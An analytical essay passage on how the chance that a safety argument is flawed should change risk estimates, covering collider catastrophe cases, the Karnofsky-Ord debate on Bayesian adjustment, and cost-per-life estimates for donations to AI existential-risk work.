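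Dar and colleagues also considered whether strange matter might be stable only up to about the mass of the Earth. Stars could then contain strange cores that nobody would notice, so the astronomical evidence would be worthless. They dismissed the possibility because it would require a coincidence with a probability of about 10⁻⁴⁹. But that number depends on an incompletely understood theory of quarks, and any realistic estimate of the chance that the theory is wrong is far larger than 10⁻⁴⁹.

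Even a correct bound on a risk can be misread. Dar and colleagues concluded that RHIC could run safely for 500 million years. Kent (2003), in *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes*, pointed out that their bound did not imply this. If the true risk were 2 in a billion per year, the collider would more likely than not destroy the Earth within that time. Over RHIC's planned ten years, the same risk means 120 expected deaths in a population of six billion. Kent doubted that anyone would have approved the experiment if it had been certain to kill 120 people. He also stressed that the figure was an upper limit and that the true risk could be zero.

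### A flaw in the safety case

*How Unlikely is a Doomsday Catastrophe?* (Tegmark and Bostrom, 2005), published after RHIC had been running for five years, described a flaw in reasoning from the Earth's survival. Anyone able to check would find the Earth intact, whether such disasters were common or rare. Evidence from other planets and old stars largely avoids this problem for strangelets and black holes. It does not help with vacuum decay, in which empty space would change into a more stable state, because the change would spread at the speed of light and nobody could observe it before it reached them.

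For that case, Tegmark and Bostrom used the fact that the Earth formed rather late, about 9.1 billion years after the Big Bang. If regions of space were often destroyed, most observers would live on planets that formed earlier. They concluded that such disasters happen less than once in a billion years. Because natural collisions should trigger them at least 1,000 times as often as colliders do, the annual risk from colliders is below 10⁻¹².

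Ord and colleagues cite this as a proven flaw in an argument central to RHIC's safety case. The flaw matters less for the strangelet bound than they suggest, because Dar and colleagues relied on distant stars, whose destruction people on Earth would survive to observe.

Kent (2005), in *Planetary catastrophe risks cannot generally be inferred from the Earth's formation date*, wrote that the correction contained a "fundamental error". If disasters strike planets at a constant rate after they form, late planets are just as likely as early ones to survive for any given time, so the rate cannot be inferred from the Earth's age. In the extended version of their paper, Tegmark and Bostrom thank Kent and others for finding loopholes in the first version. They use the formation date there mainly for vacuum decay, which could destroy a region of space before any planet formed in it.

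Kent also questioned the factor of 1,000. On the most conservative assumptions, natural collisions would trigger disasters only ten times as often as colliders, which would raise the bound to 10⁻¹⁰. Nobody had shown that the chance of those assumptions being right was small compared with 10⁻¹². In 2015, Kent corrected an error of his own, a figure in his 2003 paper that was twice as large as it should have been. The correction did not affect his conclusions.

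### The Large Hadron Collider

By 2008, the European laboratory CERN was about to start the more powerful Large Hadron Collider (LHC), and the main fear was that it would produce a black hole. Ord and colleagues worked out how reliable the safety argument had to be. The world then had 6.5 billion people, so if L is the largest acceptable number of expected deaths, P(X) must be no more than L divided by 6.5 billion. The part of P(X) that comes from argument failure has to meet the same limit:

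P(X | not A) × P(not A) ≤ L / 6,500,000,000

As an illustration, they set a limit of 1,000 expected deaths, which requires the product to be below about 1.5 in ten million. They then assumed that only one in 10,000 arguments as good as CERN's contains a serious error, which they considered generous. If the argument fails, the chance of disaster must then be below 0.15 per cent. The next table adds other failure rates and a limit of 10 deaths, roughly the most that Kent thought people would accept for RHIC.

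| Chance that the safety argument fails | Highest acceptable chance of disaster if it fails, limit of 1,000 deaths | The same, limit of 10 deaths |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 1 in 65,000 | 1 in 6.5 million |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 6,500 | 1 in 650,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 650 | 1 in 65,000 |

Ord and colleagues thought that nobody had good grounds for such low values, and concluded that CERN's report should not settle the question of safety. But they had no good grounds for higher values either, and said that people have very little idea what the chance of disaster would be if the argument failed. Anyone using the formula has to defend a value for that chance, because the formula doesn't supply one.

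The legal scholar Eric Johnson went further, suggesting in *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) that the maximum risk from the LHC had to reflect something like a 1 in 10 or 1 in 100 chance that the safety assessment was wrong. He took the 1 in 10 figure from a study, also cited by Ord and colleagues, that found flaws in about 11 per cent of statistical results in two leading journals. Most of those flaws were rounding or copying errors, which would seldom overturn a conclusion. The chance of error equals the maximum risk only if a wrong assessment makes disaster certain, and nobody claims that it does.

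CERN started the collider in 2008 and no disaster followed, but this is only weak evidence about how large the risk was. Even if the total risk had been 1 in 1,000, equivalent to 6.5 million expected deaths, there would have been a 99.9 per cent chance of no disaster.

### What a second argument adds

Independent arguments can make the possibility of error much smaller, though they never eliminate it. Suppose the reader of the one-in-a-billion report finds a second argument for the same figure. Each argument has a 1 in 1,000 chance of failing, and the catastrophe again has a 1 in 1,000 chance if both fail. If the failures are independent, both arguments fail in one case in a million, and the corrected probability drops from one in a million to about two in a billion. If the second argument also fails in one in ten of the cases where the first does, the corrected probability drops only to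 about one in ten million.

CERN's case for the LHC's safety used a series of backup arguments. The physicists Steven Giddings and Michelangelo Mangano first argued that any black holes would decay almost at once. If they did not decay, black holes from the LHC could be dangerous while those from cosmic rays were harmless only if they quickly lost their electric charge, which current physics also makes unlikely. If both points were wrong, a black hole would either take longer than the Earth's natural lifetime to consume the planet or would already have destroyed dense stars that astronomers can still see. Ord and colleagues praised this approach because each argument covers part of the risk left by the one before.

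Johnson was more suspicious because the safety case had changed so often. In 1999, physicists said that no collider in the foreseeable future could make black holes. In 2001, two teams showed that the LHC might make them. CERN then relied on the theory that black holes evaporate, until a pioneer of that theory questioned it in 2004. The 2008 paper came next. One of its authors worked at CERN, and the other was about to visit. Johnson saw signs that people were looking for reasons to support a conclusion they had already reached. If so, the arguments share a source of error even though they rely on different physics.

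Arguments from theory and observation can share errors too. The RHIC safety review, *Review of Speculative "Disaster Scenarios" at RHIC*, argued that heavy-ion collisions are a poor way to make strangelets and that small strangelets are unlikely to be stable. If the astronomical bound fails, these reasons should still lower the chance of disaster. But Kent warned that the bound also relies on theoretical assumptions, so a surprise about strange matter could undermine both the bound and these reasons. According to his *Problems with empirical bounds for strangelet production at RHIC* (2000), the revised review accepted that some properties of strangelets would invalidate every observational bound.

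Repeated checks can also miss the same mistake. One of the LHC's magnets broke apart in a test in 2007 because its designers had overlooked a simple balance of forces. Four engineering reviews between 1998 and 2002 had missed it too. In *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) measured this kind of overlap by planting 100 errors in ten psychology papers and giving them to eleven AI reviewing systems. The best system found 71 errors, and all eleven together found 93. If the best systems from each of the five developers had missed errors independently, those five together would have missed only about two, but all eleven together missed seven. Litvak had created all seven of those errors by deleting information rather than inserting a mistake. Castle Bravo's designers also made an error of omission when they left lithium-7 out of their model.

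Ord and colleagues recommend that separate groups repeat the calculations, and that others try to predict the same risk using different theories and models. They also suggest that a "red team" try to show the danger is real while a "blue team" makes an objective assessment, each revising its work in response to the other. They think such methods could often reduce the chance of error by several orders of magnitude. Litvak's results suggest that a red team should spend part of its time looking for what the blue team has left out.

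### Dropping a pencil

Ord and colleagues argue that the method does not forbid dropping a pencil, even though nobody can prove that doing so will not destroy the world. They say that nobody knows of any way a falling pencil could cause a catastrophe. It seems just as likely that the world would end because someone did not drop the pencil, so the expected losses cancel out.

The relevant question is therefore how much an action changes the chance of catastrophe. For the pencil, the change is zero as far as anyone can tell. For a collider, physicists had described a specific process that the machine could start and that would not start otherwise. Johnson makes a similar distinction in reply to the physicist Nima Arkani-Hamed, who said there was a minuscule probability that the LHC "might make dragons that might eat us up". Quantum mechanics gives almost any event a tiny probability, with or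 without a collider. The LHC's critics were relying on theories in which this particular machine could make black holes.

Kent acknowledged that the collider's results might one day contribute to a discovery that saves many lives, and that the chance of this is not necessarily small compared with the risks. Someone who counts unlikely disasters therefore has to count unlikely benefits too, and nobody has shown that the two cancel out for a collider.

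Ord and colleagues' own argument may be flawed as well. They imagine a reader who is 90 per cent sure that it is, and that she should take the report's one in a billion at face value. Her overall probability is then

0.9 × 10⁻⁹ + 0.1 × 10⁻⁶ ≈ 10⁻⁷

This probability is a tenth of their corrected figure but a hundred times the report's. To get close to one in a billion, she would have to be more than 99.9 per cent sure they were wrong.

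## Why do the two corrections give different answers to the same claim?

Karnofsky thought that allowing for a 90 per cent chance of being wrong, or even a 99.99 per cent chance, is inadequate when a claim is large enough. His first post for GiveWell compared this approach with his own method for a claim of unspecified size X. Substituting a number for X shows how much their answers differ.

### One claim, two answers

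Suppose someone tells a donor that an action is worth a million units. One unit is the standard deviation of her prior for the value of an action, and the prior's mean is zero. She thinks the argument for the claim is almost certainly worthless, and gives it a 0.01 per cent chance of being right. If the action has no effect when the argument is wrong, its expected value is

0.0001 × 1,000,000 + 0.9999 × 0 = 100

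This is as good as an action a hundred standard deviations above the average, so she should take it. Under Karnofsky's normal model, with an error as large as the estimate, the expected value is

1,000,000 / (1,000,000² + 1) ≈ 0.000001

The action is now barely better than an average one. The two answers differ by a factor of 100 million.

The donor gives the claim a weight of 1 in 10,000 whatever its size, while the weight Karnofsky gives it shrinks as the claim grows and is 1 in a trillion for a claim of a million.

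| Claim | Fixed 0.01% chance of being right | Karnofsky's normal model |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.001 | 0.1 |
| 100 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| 1,000 | 0.1 | 0.001 |
| 1 million | 100 | 0.000001 |
| 1 billion | 100,000 | 0.000000001 |

Karnofsky's statement that the proper adjustment is much larger than a 99.99 per cent discount is true only for claims above about 100. Below that, the fixed discount is larger.

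The calculations also describe different beliefs. With the fixed chance, the donor thinks the action is probably worth nothing but has a 1 in 10,000 chance of being worth a million. In the normal model, her beliefs form a single bell curve with a standard deviation of almost exactly 1, and a value near a million has a probability of roughly 1 in 10 to the power of 217 billion. Her expected value is above zero only because the curve has moved very slightly to the right. To get an answer of 100 from this model, she would have to trust the estimate of a million to within about 100, or 0.01 per cent.

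### The exchange of August 2011

Ord commented on Karnofsky's GiveWell post on 19 August, citing his own 2008 paper as evidence that he already adjusted naive estimates. Karnofsky replied the next day that the paper used the arbitrary percentage discounts he had criticised in the post, and he quoted the passage about a reader who is 90 per cent sure that Ord and colleagues are wrong. He objected that nothing ensures that the size of such a discount fits the weakness of the estimate, the strength of the prior, or the distance between them.

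On 22 August, Ord replied that his method was consistent with Bayesian probability but did not use a normal or log-normal prior, "for very good reasons". He didn't give the reasons because he thought they would take the discussion too far off topic. A week later, Karnofsky wrote that he found those priors more reasonable for existential risks and muggings than Ord seemed to. He added that his objection didn't depend on them, because Ord's framework could make an over-aggressive claim look conservative.

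The formula that Ord and colleagues use follows from the axioms of probability, so it holds for every consistent prior, including Karnofsky's. But the formula takes as an input the probability that the argument is sound, and a donor who picks a number because it sounds pessimistic may pick one that doesn't follow from any sensible prior.

A bad choice also does less damage in the 2008 paper than in the mugging. The paper is about probabilities, which cannot exceed 1, so a reader who allows for a 1 in 1,000 chance of a flaw can raise her estimate by at most 1 in 1,000. The value of an action has no upper limit, so if the donor's 0.01 per cent is too high, the error is multiplied by whatever number the mugger names.

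### An action worth V or nothing

A simple model can represent both positions. Suppose the action is worth either V or nothing, and the donor's prior probability that it is worth V is π. Someone then argues that it is worth V. The chance of her hearing such an argument is a if the action really is worth V, and b if it is worth nothing. By Bayes's rule,

odds that the argument is sound = π/(1 − π) × a/b

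The chance that it is sound, p, equals these odds divided by one plus the odds, and the action's expected value is p × V.

The donor's 0.01 per cent is a value of p, so it implies a prior. On Karnofsky's assumption about errors, a/b is only 1.65, so she must have started with odds of about 1 in 16,500 that the action was worth a million units. To reach his answer of a millionth of a unit in this model, she would have to start with odds of about 1 in 1.65 trillion. The evidence is the same in both cases, so the whole difference comes from how common she thinks such actions are.

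Suppose the argument is 100 times as likely if the claim is true as if it is false, and the prior odds are one in a million for a claim of a million. Then p is again about 0.01 per cent. The table shows how the model's expected value changes as the claim grows, under three assumptions about the prior odds.

| As the claim grows, the prior odds | Claim of 1,000 | 1 million | 1 billion | 1 trillion |
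|---|---|---|---|---|
| stay the same | 0.1 | 100 | 100,000 | 100 million |
| fall in proportion to the claim | 91 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| fall as the claim to the power 1.5 | 760 | 100 | 3 | 0.1 |

If larger effects are less probable to begin with, the donor cannot keep p at 0.01 per cent as the claim grows, unless the evidence improves enough to compensate. She also cannot assign 0.01 per cent to every claim she feels unsure about. Karnofsky (2014), in *Modeling Extreme Model Uncertainty*, observed that a rule against very small probabilities is hard to reconcile with the requirement that the probabilities of mutually exclusive events add up to no more than 100 per cent. If 20,000 people each name a different value for the same action, and she gives each of them a 0.01 per cent chance of being right, her probabilities add up to 200 per cent.

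A thin-tailed prior can be just as unjustified. Suppose a foundation has records of 100,000 proposals that each claimed a million units on similar evidence, and ten of them delivered it. The next such proposal has about a 1 in 10,000 chance of being right, and an expected value of about 100 units. Even one success would have been practically impossible under a normal prior, so anyone who trusts the records has to reject that prior. Nobody has similar records for claims about the distant future.

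A reader commenting on *How much do you believe your results* argued that strong shrinkage requires the true spread in charity quality to be about as large as the noise in the estimates, and thought this would almost never be so if charity quality has a fat tail. But errors can have fat tails too. DCP2's deworming figure was wrong by a factor of 96, which a bell curve fitted to ordinary mistakes would not have predicted.

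If both tails are fat, an estimate of a million usually means either that the effect is huge and the estimate roughly right, or that the action is ordinary and the estimate hugely wrong. A moderately large effect combined with a moderately large error is less likely, so the donor again faces roughly two possibilities, a value of V or nothing. If one action in a billion is worth a million units, and one estimate in 100,000 is too high by that much, the claim has about a 1 in 10,000 chance of being right.

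So the donor's 0.01 per cent could come from a reasonable prior. It would stay the same for larger claims if huge errors became rarer as quickly as huge effects. That may be roughly true of careful calculations, but it isn't true of claims made by muggers, who can name a larger number just as easily as a smaller one.

### What remains if the argument fails

The answer of 100 assumed that the action is worth nothing if the argument is wrong. In general, with F for the value if the argument fails, the expected value is

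p × V + (1 − p) × F

This has the same form as the shrinkage formula, with F in place of the prior mean. When p is 0.01 per cent, almost all the weight is on F, although a huge V can still make up most of the total. Raising F from 0 to 1 changes the donor's answer from 100 to 101 if the claim is a million, and from 0.001 to about 1 if the claim is 10. If failure caused just over 100 units of harm, the expected value would be negative even for the larger claim.

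F need not be zero on Karnofsky's scale. If the average action does some good, an action that achieves nothing scores below zero. She should think about what her money would do if the argument were wrong, which may be less than it would do at an average charity.

A donor can apply both corrections without double counting when each addresses a different doubt. Suppose her estimate is 4 and she would expect an error of 1 even if the argument is sound, because the inputs are imprecise. With Karnofsky's prior, shrinkage reduces the estimate to 2. She also thinks there is an even chance that the whole argument is wrong, in which case she would go back to the prior mean of zero. Her final answer is 1, the average of 2 and zero.

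Now suppose she follows Karnofsky's rule and sets the error equal to the estimate. The formula gives 4/17, or about 0.24. An error that large already allows for a failed argument, so if she halves the result to 0.12, she counts that doubt twice.

The donor can make the same mistake in the two-value model. A claim of 1,000 has an expected value of 91 in the second row of the table because she thinks it has a 9 per cent chance of being right. If she then recalls that nine in ten such arguments fail and divides by ten, she counts the same failure rate twice.

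She should also judge the chance of failure after seeing the estimate. With her prior and an error of 1, sound arguments would give an estimate of 4 or more only about once in 400 cases. If unsound arguments often give such estimates, an argument that she first gave a 50% chance of being sound should seem less likely to be sound once it gives a 4.

### A firm 50 per cent and a shaky one

Karnofsky returned to the problem in June 2014 with two gambles. One pays an investor $100 if a fair coin lands heads, and the other pays $100 if a little-known business goes public. The investor's best guess is that the business has a 60 per cent chance of going public, which he lowers to 50 per cent to be conservative. Both gambles then have expected winnings of $50, but Karnofsky thought the investor should be more hesitant about the business.

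Karnofsky objected that people often avoid very low probabilities because they don't want to be overconfident. Someone who hears that a charity will save 10⁵⁰ lives, and has no idea whether to believe it, might put the chance at one in a million or higher. The charity would then save at least 10⁴⁴ lives in expectation. Karnofsky found it absurd that being confused about the claim should make someone nearly certain about where to give.

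He also distrusted the usual test of asking what odds one would bet at. He would hesitate to offer million-to-one odds against a flying spaghetti monster behind his head, because he could lose so much. But this doesn't show that he gives the monster a probability of one in a million, since at such odds he would rather not bet either way.

He was equally opposed to lowering a probability just because it is uncertain. He proposed evaluating an action with several models instead, such as an explicit calculation, the record of similar actions and the opinions of informed people. Each model gives an expected value. The donor then estimates how far that value might move if she corrected the model's flaws and filled its gaps, and uses the standard deviation of the corrected value as the model's uncertainty. If these uncertainties are normal and uncorrelated, she can combine the models with Amodei's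 weighted average, treating the prior as one of them.

Suppose each gamble costs $40, so the calculated expected profit is $10 for both. Karnofsky imagined an investor with a poor track record. Suppose that record alone suggests a loss of $10, with an uncertainty of $10. If the coin calculation is uncertain by only $1, combining it with the track record gives an expected profit of about $9.80. The same method gives an expected loss of $8 for the business if its calculation is uncertain by $30. The investor should therefore bet on the coin and turn down the business.

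Karnofsky's *Worked example of the framework used in "Modeling Extreme Model Uncertainty"* (2014) applies the idea to Alice, who is deciding whether to invest $1,000 in a friend's start-up. She guesses that the company has a 1 in 10,000 chance of being worth $20 billion, so the expected value of her share is $20,000, though she could imagine the right figure being $20 or $20 million. The returns of similar investors suggest $1,454 after five years, and the views of two friends suggest $500. The combined distribution has a median of $960.

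If Alice calculated $10⁵⁰ but her estimate became correspondingly vaguer, the median would fall to $896. If she instead became 80 per cent confident that the right figure was at least $10,000, the median would rise to $6,569. Making the estimate more reliable therefore helps the start-up far more than making it larger.

But these are medians, and a mugging depends on means. The log-normal curve for Alice's own calculation has a median of $20,000 but is so wide that its mean is about $460 trillion. This conflicts with the framework's definition, which says the mean should equal the model's expected value. In a note added that July, Karnofsky acknowledged that very fat tails produce unrealistically high means. He maintained that his qualitative points also apply to means, but had not built an example with sensible ones.

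He believed his answer to the mugging did not need a thin-tailed prior. He would happily pay $1 for a reliable 10/N chance of saving N lives, however large N was, but would refuse a stranger on the street who claimed to offer the same thing. For the 10⁵⁰ lives, he supposed the donor's calculation was so uncertain that the corrected figure could be anything from almost zero to 10⁴⁹, with her probability spread roughly evenly on a logarithmic scale. If she combined this estimate with even a modestly informative prior about charities in general, that prior would barely change.

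This works only if the general view already has a moderate mean. If the power law for lives saved has an exponent of 1.5, its mean is 30, and a calculation that fits every value up to 10⁴⁹ equally well leaves the mean at 30. If the exponent is 0.5, the donor expects to save 10²⁵ lives after the same calculation. She can reduce this to 30 by multiplying the prior by a curve that is even on a logarithmic scale, as Karnofsky's description suggests, because such a curve favours small values and raises the exponent to 1.5. Karnofsky called the effect of the logarithmic scale a slight skew, but with this prior it changes the answer by more than 23 orders of magnitude.

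### Does only the final probability matter?

Someone who decides by final probabilities can accept most of this. In the example of the two gambles, the investor expects to lose $8 on a $40 stake. He therefore expects to get back $32 of a possible $100, so his final probability for the business is 32 per cent. One model gave 50 per cent, and he turns the business down because he has lowered that figure.

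Karnofsky partly agreed. He thought that when people ask themselves at what odds they would bet, they are usually consulting one of their models. He also thought that the overall probability of an event may be harder to find than the overall value of an action. For example, someone offered Apple shares at half the market price can be confident that the deal is good without knowing how likely the shares are to reach any particular price.

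He also made a stronger claim, that the shaky 50 per cent deserves less weight even if the investor has already tried to adjust it for his prior. If the investor has only tried, he may need to adjust it further. But if the 50 per cent already reflects his track record and everything else he knows, discounting it again counts the same doubt twice. In that case, if he faces a single choice between the two gambles and can learn nothing more, he should be indifferent unless he dislikes uncertainty for its own sake.

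Equal final probabilities can still call for different actions if he can learn more before he chooses. Suppose he could spend an afternoon with the company's accounts and learn whether its chance of going public is 20 or 80 per cent, which he thinks equally likely. He would invest at 80 per cent, for an expected profit of $40, and keep his money at 20 per cent. This raises his expected profit from $10 to $20, so the afternoon is worth up to $10 to him, while studying the coin is worth nothing.

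## What do the corrections do to estimates of lives saved by AI risk work?

Bostrom's case for reducing existential risk counts future generations. A donor can leave them out and count only the 8 billion or so people alive today. Her estimate is then a product of three factors:

lives saved = probability of catastrophe × share of it the money removes × lives lost if it happens

Greaves and MacAskill supposed that $1 billion would lower the probability of an AI catastrophe by 0.001 per cent. If the probability is 10 per cent to begin with, the money removes one ten-thousandth of the risk, and the product is

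10% × 0.0001 × 8 billion = 80,000 lives

The AI grants cost $12,500 per life saved. The programmes in GiveWell's *Our Top Charities* (2025) save a life for an estimated $3,500 to $5,500, so on these figures the AI grants save less than half as many lives per dollar.

The three factors are not equally uncertain. Suppose the probability and the number of lives could each easily be off by a factor of 2, and the share removed by a factor of 100. These errors are 0.3, 0.3 and 2 orders of magnitude. If they are independent, the error of the product is √(0.3² + 0.3² + 2²), or about 2.04 orders of magnitude. Learning the probability and the number of lives exactly would reduce it only to 2.

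### The probability and the death toll

Surveys give some idea of the existential risk from AI. *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.’s Existential Risk?* (Jones 2025) cites a survey by Katja Grace and colleagues, published in 2024, of more than 2,500 researchers with papers in leading AI outlets. The respondents' median estimate was 5 or 10 per cent, depending on the wording of the question, and the means were above 10 per cent.

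Suppose the donor believes 10 per cent because of a particular argument. She thinks there is a 30 per cent chance that the argument is flawed, and in that case she would put the probability at 2 per cent. Allowing for argument failure gives

0.7 × 10% + 0.3 × 2% = 7.6%

Her estimate of lives saved falls by about a quarter. Even if she thought the argument had a 90 per cent chance of being flawed, and that the probability would be only 0.1 per cent if it were, her overall probability would still be about 1.1 per cent. That is a ninth of the original figure, whereas argument failure can cause thousandfold changes when the reported probability is one in a billion.

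If her 10 per cent comes from a survey instead, the researchers may already have allowed for flaws in their arguments, in which case she should not adjust the figure.

A flawed argument can also understate the risk. The philosophers Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne built a model that starts from the ways humanity might survive powerful AI, including technical limits that stop anyone from building it. Another philosopher, Kate Vredenburgh, objected that such limits would not guarantee safety. Widespread use of weaker AI could gradually make connected institutions fragile until a shock brought them down, much as banks ran down their cash reserves for decades without visible harm before the financial crisis. If discovering a flaw of this kind would raise the donor's estimate of the risk from 10 per cent to 20, the same 30 per cent chance of a flaw raises it to 13 per cent.

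Even the number of lives, which looks like the firmest factor, may be too high, because an existential catastrophe need not kill everyone. Humanity might permanently lose control of its future while most people survive. If such outcomes account for half the probability, the donor should halve the expected deaths. A later catastrophe would also take fewer years of life from people alive today. Jones values an American life at $10 million today but at only $7.5 million if the catastrophe is ten years away, because a typical 40-year-old will then have 30 years left to live instead of 40. Malaria mostly kills children under five, who have more years to lose. Together, these adjustments might lower the estimate by a factor of three or four.

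### Eight lives per dollar

Anna Salamon's estimate was far more optimistic than $12,500 per life. She presented it at the 2009 Singularity Summit, the annual conference of the Singularity Institute, an AI safety charity that later became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). The New Atlantis (2009) reported two of her inputs, a 7 per cent risk from AI and about 7 billion lives affected. A reader commenting on a fundraising appeal by the Singularity Institute (2011) transcribed the result: "Per $100 of funding, also something like 800 lives." That is about 12 cents per life.

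The two recorded inputs imply the third factor. A 7 per cent chance of losing 7 billion lives is 490 million expected deaths. At eight lives per dollar, $1 million would remove 1.6 per cent of the risk, and about $61 million would remove all of it. Salamon may have meant the estimate to apply only to the next few dollars given to a tiny field, where the first dollars can do much more than later ones. But the number of lives saved per dollar would have to fall steeply long before donors had spent $61 million.

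Salamon told her audience not to trust the calculation too much, since it contained many simplifications and estimated figures, and to redo it more carefully if the stakes looked high. She also said she had discussed it with many people and that the bargain seemed robust, though a slower transition to advanced AI might make it a tenth as large. Some years later she wrote that the issue now seemed more complicated, that her estimate had come down but was still high, and that she would no longer call any particular calculation robust.

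Critics often quoted the figure as eight lives per dollar given to MIRI. A defender replied that Salamon had been estimating the value of making advanced AI go well, and that MIRI was pursuing only one way to do that. If so, a donor to MIRI would also need to adjust the figure for how much MIRI's own work contributed.

*Safety Culture and the Marginal Effect of a Dollar*, another early estimate, is easier to check because it sets out every step. It puts the risk from AI at 10 per cent and supposes that 30 per cent of AI researchers do not take safety seriously but would after 100 good papers on it. At $100,000 per paper, persuading them all would cost $10 million, and the calculation treats this as removing 30 per cent of the risk. Each dollar therefore reduces the risk by 3 × 10⁻⁹. The writer multiplied this by the 7 billion people then alive, got "a little over two" lives per dollar, and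 was immediately suspicious of a model that gave such a large number.

The multiplication is off by a factor of ten, because 3 × 10⁻⁹ times 7 billion is 21. Such an error is easy to miss when no one knows roughly what the answer should be. A larger problem is the assumption that persuading 30 per cent of researchers removes 30 per cent of the danger. Researchers who take safety seriously may not know how to make a system safe, and the unpersuaded ones might build the dangerous system.

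### How likely does the estimate have to be?

The 2013 reply to Karnofsky examined how much doubt Salamon's estimate could withstand, assuming that the money either does what she said or achieves nothing. It rounded her figure to 10 cents per life and compared it with aid that saves a life for $1,000. The two save the same expected number of lives per dollar if her estimate has a 1 in 10,000 chance of being right.

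Without the rounding, the break-even chance is 1 in 8,000. It is even lower with GiveWell's current figures (averages for money it directed in 2022 to 2024), because the cost of aid is higher in those figures.

| Alternative use of the money | Cost per life saved | Chance at which eight lives per dollar breaks even |
|---|---|---|
| Aid, as assumed in 2013 | $1,000 | 1 in 8,000 |
| Vitamin A supplements | $3,500 | 1 in 28,000 |
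| Seasonal malaria medicine | $4,000 | 1 in 32,000 |
| Cash incentives for vaccination | $4,500 | 1 in 36,000 |
| Bed nets | $5,500 | 1 in 44,000 |

The 2013 reply concluded that only an extreme prior could make AI work the worse choice, and that the prior would have to be even more extreme than these odds suggest because the existence of the estimate is evidence too. Most charities are ordinary local ones that don't produce plausible calculations of enormous effects. If such a calculation is 100 times more likely to appear when the effect is real than when it isn't, a donor who ends up at 1 in 36,000 after seeing it must have started at about 1 in 3.6 million.

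This depends on which projects the donor uses for comparison. Local charities may never produce estimates this large, but anyone with a plan to prevent a global disaster can multiply a few guesses by 7 billion. If most of those plans would fail, and their supporters can all produce similar estimates, a donor is hardly more likely to see such an estimate when the effect is real than when it isn't. The donor's starting odds then need not be much lower than 1 in 36,000.

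The break-even chance is also low because the claim is so large. If Salamon had claimed 800 lives saved per dollar, a hundred times more, the break-even chance would have been 1 in 3.6 million, even though a larger claim from the same evidence should be harder to believe.

The all-or-nothing bet ignores intermediate cases. Salamon's figure could be a thousand times too high, and the money would still save a life for every $125. It is better to say that the donor breaks even if her money saves at least 1/36,000 as many lives as Salamon claimed, averaged over everything the donor thinks possible. At today's population, $1 billion would then have to lower the probability of catastrophe by about 0.003 percentage points, which is 1/2,700 of the risk if the risk is 7.6 per cent.

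The asteroid search is a useful comparison because scientists can measure what the money does. The 2013 reply estimates that about $100 million removed a one-in-a-million chance of extinction. Counting 8 billion people, this is 8,000 expected lives at $12,500 each. The estimate assumes that someone could have deflected an asteroid found on course for the Earth. So if only present people count, the search cost more per life than any of GiveWell's top charities, even though it was one of the most successful programmes ever aimed at an existential risk.

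Salamon's figure implies that AI work is about 100,000 times better than the asteroid search. The 2013 reply accepted that such a gap needs explaining, because funders should have taken the best opportunities first. It suggested that AI is harder to think about than asteroids, that experts disagree about whether the danger exists, and that people dismiss ideas that sound absurd. Preparing for small asteroids also helps against large ones, while guarding against ordinary software viruses does little to prepare for human-level AI. The reply conceded that all of this is also evidence that there is no problem to solve.

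### How much risk does a dollar remove?

Jones, an economist at Stanford, published a model in 2025 that values AI risk work but excludes any benefit to future generations. It assumes a 1 per cent chance that AI causes human extinction, with the risk arriving after ten years. Spending can remove at most half of this risk. Spending one year's GDP would achieve half of that maximum reduction, lowering the probability of extinction by 0.25 percentage points.

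With these inputs, the optimal spending in the model is 15.8 per cent of GDP a year for ten years. Jones also ran 10 million simulations with varied inputs. Optimal spending was at least 1 per cent of GDP a year in about 65 per cent of them and zero in a third, mostly because the risk was very small or money did little to reduce it.

The recommendation of 15.8 per cent cannot be right on those inputs. Jones calculates that eliminating all the removable risk would be worth about 60 per cent of one year's GDP, but spending 15.8 per cent a year for ten years would cost 158 per cent. The model appears to count a decade of spending as a single year's. The recommendation also looks too high when checked directly, because lowering each person's risk of death by 0.25 percentage points is worth $25,000 at $10 million per life, less than a third of a year's GDP per American (about $85,000). According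 to Gilson (2026), Jones himself says that he can't tell people exactly what the right number is.

A donor can still use the inputs to work out a cost per life. A year of American GDP is about $29 trillion. If spending it lowers the risk for all 8 billion people by 0.25 percentage points, it saves 20 million lives in expectation, at about $1.4 million each. The next table compares this with the earlier estimates. Greaves and MacAskill's row assumes a risk of 10 per cent, because they gave only the reduction in risk.

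| Estimate | Risk of catastrophe | Share of the risk that $1 million removes | Cost per life |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Safety Culture and the Marginal Effect of a Dollar*, corrected | 10% | 3% | 5 cents |
| Salamon | 7% | 1.6% | 12 cents |
| Greaves and MacAskill | 10% | 1 in 10 million | $12,500 |
| Jones | 1% | 1 in 120 million | $1.4 million |

The risks in the table differ by a factor of 10, and the shares of risk removed differ by a factor of about 3.5 million. Some of the gap in shares is reasonable, because the estimates describe spending on different scales. The first two concern small sums in a field that hardly existed, while Jones considers spending a noticeable part of a whole economy. But on his curve the first dollar does only about 1.4 times as much as the average dollar in the first year's GDP. If a small field contains a few unusually good projects, the first million dollars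 could do thousands of times more than that. No one has measured the effect at either scale.

People also disagree about how much of the risk money could ever remove. One reader discussing Salamon's figure on LessWrong guessed that even unlimited funding would lower the total risk by only about 1 per cent. Another replied that nobody should be so confident that people have so little control over the future. Jones assumed as his baseline that money could remove half the risk, and let his simulations range from none of it to all of it.

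A donor also has to consider what would have happened without her donation. If another funder would have paid for the same research, her money doesn't reduce risk through that project, although it may free the other funder's money for something else. GiveWell misjudged this even for bed nets, which are much easier to count than the results of research.

### Both corrections together

Suppose a donor's prior for the cost per life saved by work on global risks is log-normal, with a median of $450,000 and a standard deviation of one order of magnitude. The median project then costs 100 times as much per life saved as a GiveWell charity that saves a life for $4,500, and about one project in 44 is at least as cost-effective as that charity.

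She starts with Jones's model and replaces his 1 per cent risk with the 7.6 per cent she got by allowing for the chance that the argument is flawed. With his other inputs unchanged, the cost falls from $1.4 million to about $190,000 per life. She then shrinks this figure and the estimates by Salamon and by Greaves and MacAskill on a logarithmic scale. The table shows the money spent divided by the lives she should expect it to save, for errors of one, two and three orders of magnitude.

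| Estimate | Before shrinking | Error of 1 order | Error of 2 orders | Error of 3 orders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Salamon | 12 cents | $63 | $2,600 | $9,100 |
| Greaves and MacAskill | $12,500 | $20,000 | $26,000 | $29,000 |
| Jones, with a 7.6% risk | $190,000 | $78,000 | $45,000 | $38,000 |

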